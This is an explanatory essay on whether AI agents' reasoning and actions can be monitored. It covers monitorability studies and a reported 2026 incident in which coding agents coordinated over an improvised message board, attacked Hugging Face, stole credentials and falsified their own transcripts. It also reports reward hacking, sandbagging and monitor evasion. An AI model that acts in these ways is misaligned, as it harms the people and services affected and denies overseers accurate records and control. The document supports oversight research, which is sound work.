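Developers could treat notes in a similar way, because they can check a note against the session that produced it. A grader with the transcript could penalise a note that turned permission to delete one to-do file into a general permission, even if the note was clearly worded. This should make notes more accurate, but it might not make the agent much safer, since Liang and colleagues couldn't consistently predict unsafe actions from how broad a note was.

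## What monitors detect from actions and from reasoning

In most published comparisons, an action-only monitor, which sees only tool calls and final answers, catches much less misbehaviour than a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, although it does well when the act itself is incriminating. If everything that left the chain of thought reappeared just as legibly in the tool calls, the two monitors should catch about the same amount, and offloading would do little harm to oversight.

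### Two cheats that a text search could find

Baker and colleagues made this comparison while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model. The model had to add features to software until every test passed, and it learned two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. The researchers used GPT-4o to check for cheating, with the same instructions in two set-ups. One provided only the tool calls and outputs, and the other added the chain of thought.

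| | Actions only | Actions and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Early exits caught | 40% | 93% |
| Skipped tests caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both cheats together | 60% | 95% |
| Alarms that matched one of the two cheats | 81% | 77% |

Out of every 100 cheats, the action-only monitor missed 40 and the other monitor missed 5. The last row is weak evidence about false alarms, because the monitors were looking for any kind of cheating and some of the unmatched alarms may have been correct.

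The researchers identified the runs that had really cheated with a simple text search for the telltale commands, so the agent's actions contained everything needed to detect both cheats. The action-only monitor still often missed them, probably because a command like `exit(0)` is also a normal way to end a program. A sentence in the reasoning about getting past the tests shows what the command is for.

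Overseers can search for a known trick without reading any reasoning, but somebody has to notice the trick first. The monitor flagged the skipped tests before OpenAI's staff did. It also caught rarer cheats that worked only on particular tasks, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution. Baker and colleagues had no text search for those rarer cheats, so they couldn't measure how many the monitors missed.

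The experiment covers two simple cheats and uses a monitor that is now old. A stronger model might recognise more from the code alone. The monitor that performed better also saw the actions, so the figures measure what reasoning adds to actions, not what a monitor can learn from reasoning alone.

### OpenAI's three kinds of test

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested the two sources separately. Some of their monitors saw only the chain of thought, some saw only tool calls, tool results and final answers, and some saw everything. The monitor's job was to predict a specific property of the agent's behaviour. The tests come in three kinds:

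- Intervention evaluations change one thing in the input, for instance by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and measure how far the answers shift. The monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the model.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given how far it travels before it decays. Experts listed three acceptable solutions, and the monitor has to find signs of one of them.
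- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where researchers can check what the agent did. If an agent passes the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of the cheating.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 runs out of 1,000, and a monitor flags 80 of those and 90 of the 900 honest runs. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

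The score stays the same if the agent cheats more often, which matters when comparing models that misbehave at different rates. With 500 cheating runs and 500 honest ones, the same monitor would still score 0.72. The more common F1 score would rise from 0.59 to 0.84 because more of the alarms would be correct, even though the monitor had not improved.

The formula needs adjusting for two of the three kinds of evaluation. In a process evaluation, a wrong answer may come from the right method with an arithmetic error, so there are no dependable negative cases. Guan and colleagues set the true negative rate to 1, so a monitor could get a perfect score by always outputting yes. They checked for this with hand-written examples.

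In an intervention evaluation, nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused, so the researchers use the same lower bound as in the thyroid experiment. In their worked example, a model picks the hinted answer 25 per cent of the time by guessing and 85 per cent of the time with the hint. By this bound, the hint caused at least 71 per cent of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags that share gets full marks for detection. But the model in the example follows the hint 80 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint caused 94 per cent of them (0.80/0.85). A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks, so high scores on these tests somewhat overstate detection.

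### How large the gap is, and what it measures

Averaged over the whole suite, monitors that saw only actions did poorly. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better at every level of reasoning effort, and monitors that saw everything did better still. Seeing more of the record does not always help, though. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases in which text in an agent's final response fooled a monitor.

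Only six of the 13 evaluations gave the agent tools, so the average is a weaker test of the prediction about tool calls than it looks.

| Kind of evaluation | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Advice that might depend on remembered facts about the user | Two sets of health questions, moral judgements, science and maths with hints, deliberate underperformance |
| Process | None | Maths, physics |
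| Outcome-property | Impossible coding tasks, tasks with missing or broken tools, sabotage of OpenAI's code, secret side tasks, tests for scheming | None |

Without tools, an action-only monitor can read only the final answer. If that answer is little more than the letter C, the monitor can't tell from it that a hint influenced the model. A poor score on these tests doesn't show that code is hard to read, since they involved no code. Comparing the two columns can't settle whether it is, because nearly all the tests with tools also belong to a different kind of evaluation. Baker and colleagues' experiment is smaller but gives better evidence on this question, since their agent did all its work through tools.

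Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a series of models trained over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. It found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, and was much easier to monitor. Developers could therefore choose the smaller model, though it would need more computing power to run and be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this small loss of ability a monitorability tax.

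The tests varied reasoning effort, not the amount of work the agent did in code. Moving work into scripts also reduces written reasoning, but it may not make an agent as hard to monitor as lower reasoning effort does, because a script may replace only arithmetic, while lower effort can remove the model's remarks about its purpose.

In a test on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, letting the monitor think for longer improved its score faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it could not, so the gap between the two widened. OpenAI also had some success with asking the agent questions afterwards, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they read the agent's reasoning about the question than when they read only its reply. This method requires no work until someone suspects a problem, so an overseer could use it on a single puzzling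 script.

### Incriminating acts and ambiguous ones

The averages don't show how detection differs between kinds of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, many severe acts are so destructive that a monitor could flag them without seeing the agent's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour can look exactly like an honest mistake.

In a simulated break-in, OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to attack a decoy storage system. When they also told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought missed some of these attacks, but a monitor with the full record of Astra's behaviour caught every one. When Astra wrote no reasoning, that record contained only its actions, so the actions were enough to detect the attack.

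Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, can be hard to detect from an agent's actions alone. Suppose an agent submits a change to a calendar program that fails in leap years. The faulty code is the same whether the agent overlooked leap years or left the fault in on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of internal software tasks, removed that instruction from the record and gave the rest to the first stage of its production monitoring system. That stage flagged fewer than half of the sandbagged tasks. When OpenAI had also told Astra to avoid detection, the same stage flagged 2.1 per cent.

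Candid reasoning can settle cases where the actions are ambiguous. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, a specialised monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all the sandbagging by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the testers had told Sol to hide it. When the testers gave Astra the same instruction, the monitor caught less than 11 per cent. Without candid reasoning, an overseer can't rely on the actions here, because wrong answers alone could hardly show that a model was sandbagging.

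An action-only monitor can tell what some programs are for by reading their code, but not others. It could find the aim of the network-attack search in the scoring rule. The plan-scoring program with ten thousand weights, however, would look the same whether its author wanted the best plan or a particular supplier's plan.

### Reasoning that a task needs but that still omits the cause

Bürger and colleagues found the same kind of omission in a second medical test, with 48 possible conditions, as in the thyroid experiment. The patient's age and sex both affected the diagnosis more often than they were used in the reasoning. Models often copy out the whole patient record before they start to reason, so mentioning a fact didn't count as using it. A second model checked whether the reasoning actually used the fact.

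Bürger and colleagues conclude that asking whether a task needs written reasoning is too crude. They distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What the model needs the text for | In the medical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could have given the diagnosis at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to work through the laboratory values, but could add the effect of age at the end |
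| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor is looking for | Age slightly changes many steps of the necessary reasoning |
| 3 | Many consecutive forward passes mainly about that property | The model has to reason at length about age itself |

Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. Earlier experiments had found nearly perfect monitoring when models needed to reason in text, and they think those experiments were probably at level 3. Even at level 3, they expect monitoring to work only if training hasn't pushed the model to hide things and the model can't easily control what it writes.

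An action-only monitor would have done no better on these tests, since a diagnosis doesn't show which facts led to it. Overseers who suspect a hidden bias may have to compare an agent's behaviour with and without the suspected fact, as the researchers did, rather than rely on its reasoning or tool calls to reveal the bias.

Tools could change the level of a task, making it easier or harder for the overseer to monitor. If the model had to write a diagnostic program, the patient's sex might appear as an explicit term in a formula, where anyone could see it. But a long calculation about age, which would have taken many forward passes at level 3, could become one call to a trained classifier. The medical tests gave the models no tools, so they don't show which is more common.

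### Astra's lower scores

OpenAI's September 2026 system card applies Guan and colleagues' suite, with three added tests, to Astra and Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol itself was the monitor.

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when Astra reasoned for longer |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

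Some of the readable evidence was lost, because a monitor that saw everything did worse than before. The first two rows alone could be explained by evidence moving from the reasoning into the actions, but that would not have made this monitor worse. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those limited to actions.

OpenAI's breakdown makes the improvement in the action-only score less encouraging. In two tests, Astra disclosed more often in its final answers that it had used a hint or a patient's own opinion, which is a real gain. In a test where both models covertly leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard to conceal them. Two other gains came mostly from monitor errors or a handful of cases.

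Most of the fall in the reasoning-only score came from short chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. Two tests still showed a gap when the researchers compared reasoning of equal length. In one, patients' opinions of what was wrong with them shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that sounded independent of those opinions. In impossible coding tasks, Astra was also more likely to describe a workaround as ordinary restructuring, while Sol more plainly described it as bypassing a constraint.

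The monitor may account for part of the difference. Guan and colleagues warned that OpenAI's monitors might follow the reasoning of OpenAI's models more easily than that of other companies' models. Sol might likewise be better at reading Sol's reasoning than Astra's.

The monitors' ranking changed when OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring. In a sabotage test in a copy of OpenAI's software environment, monitors that had access to the agent's actions were significantly better at detecting sabotage than those that had access only to its reasoning. A specialised monitor with the full record caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well because it sometimes detected a problem but assigned it too low a priority to alert the security team.

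That reversal makes sense because a model with enough control over its reasoning can avoid mentioning the sabotage there, but it still has to act to commit it. Most agents in the earlier tests hadn't been told to hide anything, and their reasoning explained actions that would otherwise have been ambiguous. Reasoning seems more informative than actions unless the agent is controlling what it writes, in which case actions seem more reliable. An overseer who doesn't know whether the agent is doing this needs to monitor both.

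### What is known about the cause

Astra can control its chain of thought far better than its predecessors. Testers measure this by giving the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. Astra can also do much more without writing out its reasoning. Both abilities could reduce what a monitor sees, but they don't by themselves explain why Astra reveals less when nobody has asked it to.

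OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it published the system card. It was fairly confident that it had not significantly graded the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes in architecture didn't explain the greater control. Control had grown during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and had grown along with the ability to work without written reasoning. In remarks quoted in the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

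According to the commentary, greater ability explains much of the drop but probably not all of it. The drop was bigger than earlier trends suggested, and previous OpenAI research had found that reinforcement learning reduced control. It was also concentrated in tests where a model might have reason to avoid having its reasoning read, such as those involving destructive actions, secret side tasks and health advice. The commentary suggests that Astra may have learned from its training data that companies read chains of thought. That is possible, but the pattern could also arise because a model may need less written reasoning for a destructive command than for a physics problem.

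In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that both reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. They also found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning. This needn't contradict the system card, which ruled out architecture only as an explanation for control. Pachocki and colleagues expect that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathered further evidence for the link between predicting text well and reasoning without writing. If the link holds, models are becoming harder to monitor partly because developers are improving their text prediction. But correlations across models can't show how much each factor contributed to Astra's drop.

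*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the correlation between control and monitorability depended on the form of control and the monitoring test. Some more direct evidence that control can matter comes from Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026). In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, they found that training models to reason in the voices of different characters made their reasoning less revealing, though the training included no examples of evasion.

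### The same task with and without tools

None of these studies isolates the effect of offloading. To do that, researchers would have to give an agent the same task with and without the ability to run code, and compare how much a monitor detects in each case. No published study appears to have done this.

OpenAI's work on Astra comes close to measuring how offloading affects monitoring in two places. When OpenAI tested what Astra could do with its reasoning switched off, it included tasks that demanded an immediate number, so that the model couldn't shift its reasoning into tool calls or a long answer. This removed offloading from the test instead of measuring it. In the test with secret mathematics problems, the monitor also checked tool calls for calculations. There was no matching version without tools, so the results can't show whether tools made the secret work easier or harder to spot.

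A proper experiment would need tasks that the agent can solve either way, since tools would otherwise change how often it succeeds as well as how it works. It would also need a known fact for the monitor to discover, such as a hint that the researchers had planted or a cheat they could verify. The three kinds of monitor would then read the runs. The scores below are invented, but they show how the results could tell apart evidence that had moved and evidence that had gone:

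| What the monitor sees | Without tools | With tools, if the evidence moved | With tools, if it was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Actions only | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The reasoning-only score falls equally in both cases, so a study that reported only that score would miss the difference. The result would surely vary with the program too. An agent that adds up expenses in a script might fall in the third column and one that ranks plans with learned weights in the fourth, so the experiment would have to cover several kinds of code. It should also include a monitor that can rerun the agent's programs with other inputs. Much of the argument for code as a readable record depends on that ability, which a monitor that only reads the text of a tool call lacks.

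## Whether the record can be read in full and trusted

Rerunning an agent's programs is useful only if the overseer has an accurate copy of them and enough time to study what they do. Agents now write code, messages and transcripts much faster than people can read them. After an incident in July 2026, investigators also found that some agents had added false entries to their own transcripts.

### A proof that computers checked in a day

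On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and there was no paper, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

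Someone reading 300 lines an hour, or one every 12 seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year would need about 28 years to get through it. Lean's users certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
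2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first check requires people to read anything. The statement is a few lines long, but it relies on other definitions in the library. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes repeating the work on a university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone can run the checks again.

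The checks establish that the theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Rubinstein has started writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. The draft doesn't prove this inequality but reduces it to thirteen further assumptions, some of them taken from the Lean code.

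On 25 November, a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared. At 300 lines an hour, a person could read it in 32 working days, although many lines would surely take longer than 12 seconds to understand. The same kind of computer check confirmed the shorter proof, so nobody has to trust the process that shortened it. A person may therefore have to read much less than the original artifact, if someone can produce a shorter version and a computer can confirm that it does the same job.

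A mathematician who understood every line of the proof still wouldn't know how Alpöge and Claude found it. Torres cites an account in which Alpöge guided the model through months of repeated work. A finished proof can leave out the failed attempts, the hints and the reasons for trying one approach before another, because a proof checker doesn't need them. For a theorem, these omissions hardly matter to an overseer, since a proof is valid whatever its author's motives were, but they do matter for software that people will run.

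### A program that people can only test

In July 2026, parallel Claude Code agents translated Jarred Sumner's Bun project from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. The table compares how long a person would need to read the three artifacts, again assuming eight-hour days and 250 working days a year.

| Artifact | Lines | At 300 lines an hour | At one line a second |
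|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof, first version | 17,000,000 | 28 years | 2.4 years |
| Lean proof, short version | 76,000 | 32 working days | 3 working days |
| Bun's original Zig code | 535,000 | 223 working days | 19 working days |

Reading the original code would take longer than the port did, even at a line a second, and a reviewer would have to read both versions to compare them. The agents ported almost 49,000 lines a day, about 20 times as many as a careful reader could review. Twenty reviewers could have kept up, but each would have seen only a twentieth of the code and might have missed faults that depend on how distant parts work together.

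No proof checker can do this reading for them, because nobody has a short formal statement of everything Bun should do. The closest thing to one is the old program, which is itself half a million lines long. Developers instead test such a port, for example by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results. Tests only sample a program's behaviour. If a fault affects a share *f* of all inputs, and a team tests *n* inputs chosen at random, the chance that every test passes is

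(1 − *f*)^*n*

If a fault affects one input in 10,000, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The team would need about 30,000 tests to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

Developers aim good tests at likely mistakes, so these usually do better than random tests. They do worse against a fault that someone has hidden on purpose. A program could fail only when it receives one particular number out of billions of billions, which no realistic amount of testing would find. Someone reading the right few lines might notice the fault at once. An overseer who has to rely on tests therefore has more reason to care how and why an agent wrote the code than a mathematician has to care how and why someone wrote a checked proof.

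### The Hugging Face incident

The same month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

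The agents all installed software packages from the same internal service. One agent, stuck on a task it had judged impossible, noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents might see the folder names. It put a request for help in one, and within hours more than 50 agents were posting replies and their own requests.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, running their own commands on its servers and copying credentials and private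 data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents used the board as a shared external memory in text. When a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, the founder posted its notes for the newcomer. The newcomer read them, skipped an inspection the founder had already done, and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Anyone who read only the newcomer's transcript would have seen a plan that began in another agent's reasoning.

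A person could, in theory, have read the messages. There were about 63,000, not counting the files, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 175 hours. But the agents wrote in a dense shorthand. The founder's first request ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", which meant that nothing in the target program used the faulty code's output. METR found such messages hard to interpret without the surrounding transcripts, although other agents seemed to understand them immediately, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

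The files were even harder to read. Agents encoded each one and split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so files accounted for about 87 per cent of the board's 1.2 million entries. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer. Text memory can therefore meet the definition of readable even when most of its contents remain unread.

### What the reasoning added

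An investigator could learn from the board alone who asked for what, which discoveries spread and when the attack grew. The chains of thought were more useful for finding out why the agents attacked. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without using the specified weakness. Their reasoning shows they expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the grading worked, and METR concludes that this was their main reason for attacking Hugging Face.

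OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Some of the difference between the accounts may come from the agents' mixed motives. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The same downloads would fit either motive, so the tool calls could not have shown which was the main one.

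Agents also acknowledged openly in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

Hundreds of agents spent days planning the attack, and their written reasoning revealed much of the planning even though the results passed through a shared memory. This supports the readable-thinking argument better than most laboratory tests do, but the argument holds only if someone reads the reasoning.

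### The alerts that came first

OpenAI was not monitoring these agents' chains of thought closely. Its monitoring had focused on staff using models for coding, rather than on research work such as training and evaluation. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, to measure what the models could do.

Other warnings did reach people. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an earlier message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access, so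 they rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents only on 20 July, after another security alert.

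OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and METR did not check it. The June alert also led staff to the message board, but they did not stop the run, so an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Under new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

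### False and missing entries

Many of the agents looked for ways to make their transcripts misleading because they expected a grader to read them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, or about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that the agent had successfully falsified, so the record didn't match what had happened on the computer. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. They think the true number is somewhat higher, since their search missed some cases, including one involving the board's founder. They also can't rule out subtler falsifications.

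OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the transcripts METR got from OpenAI contained the false entries. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries. METR found no successful case of rewriting. Neither report explains the difference.

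An action-only monitor depends entirely on the part of the record that these agents falsified. Also reading the chain of thought helped expose the problem, because agents often wrote there that a test had worked. The transcripts also showed the steps they took to prepare.

Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity for more ordinary reasons. When the software reset an agent's working environment, the latest part of its transcript could disappear, along with the agent's memory of it. METR found one agent reasoning about messages that it had apparently written but didn't remember. Some transcripts also ended while the agent was still working.

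The investigators could measure these gaps only because OpenAI kept giving them more data. They visited for two days and began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. A second batch brought the total to about 285, but their checks suggested that this covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30 per cent. On a third visit, they received a much fuller set, which OpenAI had chosen by a simple search for agents that used the board. To test this set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely author of another six.

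The investigators were also limited to six days on site, had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves, and could not run the main model. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded a later attack on its own infrastructure, and could remove confidential material. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits even more frightening than the incident's details. METR, however, praised OpenAI for sharing so much while its own inquiry was still under way.

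### AI systems as readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so two million tokens would take 100 hours. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take one person 65 years of full-time work. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute with its models. At that rate, AI systems could in principle process the same text in under seven minutes.

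The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI on this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often with many sub-agents, searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour and picked out passages for people to read. They also traced messages to their authors and worked out when each action took place. This kind of investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the agents.

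These AI readers made mistakes that METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would mostly have avoided. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators again had more text than they could check.

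Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR acknowledges it can't rule out that Sol lied or was deliberately misleading. It adds that reading about agents helping each other might have made Sol more likely to do so. The investigators saw no specific instance of this, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

Hugging Face investigated the attack with a model from a different company, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. An outside model has less obvious reason to protect the agents it is reading about, but it might be worse at following their shorthand if the agents understood each other partly because they were near-copies. Using both kinds of reader and examining their disagreements would probably be better than using either alone, though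 both could miss the same thing.

People can check an AI reader's claims by sampling them, provided that each claim points to an exact passage. If someone checks 300 claims chosen at random and finds no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the claims are wrong, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Omissions are harder to detect because the person has to search material that the AI reader didn't flag. If one message out of 70,000 reveals the purpose of an attack, a random sample of 300 has less than a one-in-two-hundred chance of including it. A partial remedy is to plant known examples in the record beforehand and count how many the AI reader finds, although a real plan may look different from the planted ones.

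### Keeping a dependable record

A record is more dependable if the agent can't write to it. Some agents in the incident edited or deleted log files inside their own working environments. This didn't affect the transcripts METR received, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But separate storage protects an entry only after it arrives. If an agent interferes with the software that reports what a command did, the log will store a false report. To detect this, an overseer would need to compare the log with a second record from a part of the system the agent doesn't control, such as the network.

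Detecting later changes is cheap. The logging software can give each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here *H* is a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short number and gives a completely different number if the text changes at all. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so anyone with a trusted copy of the latest one can detect the change. At 32 bytes each, fingerprints for all 1.2 million entries on the message board would take about 38 megabytes. It takes more resources to store the full text, run the separate systems, and protect a log that may contain passwords, customers' data and working attack code.

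To replay a program's run, an overseer needs the log, the exact code, its inputs, the package versions, the random numbers it used and whatever outside services returned. The Lean proof is close to ideal to replay, since it depends directly only on Mathlib and gives the same result on any computer. The attack on Hugging Face is close to the worst case, because the company's servers have changed since July, the stolen credentials no longer work, and nobody should repeat the commands. An overseer can only play back the saved responses, which don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

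Replaying a model's reasoning also requires the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. Keeping such a model available to investigators would require secure computers and strict access controls.

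A record should connect each artifact to the call that made it. METR had to reconstruct most of these connections. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had seen a clock, then estimated the times in between. In their tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The software could have made this reconstruction unnecessary by storing the time and a call identifier with every entry.

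The identifiers take up little space, but every service that an agent can write to has to record them, including those that nobody thinks of as memory, such as the package service. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs used that service with the same login, which makes it harder to tell agents apart. Giving each agent its own login takes more work to administer, but it also covers services that agents improvise as memory.

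The agents on the message board had a similar problem, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, at least 19 had published keys for checking signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. METR found at least one agent that acted on a signed message apparently without verifying it, a mistake that human overseers could easily make too.

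With all these measures, an overseer could establish that an agent asked for access to a private dataset, when it asked, which message it had just read and what it received. The overseer still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted answers to its task, clues about the grader or something for another agent. METR's evidence about such purposes came largely from the agents' chains of thought, which they showed no interest in falsifying. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the agents didn't falsify their reasoning because they didn't expect a grader to use it, and grading it could give later agents a reason to falsify it too.
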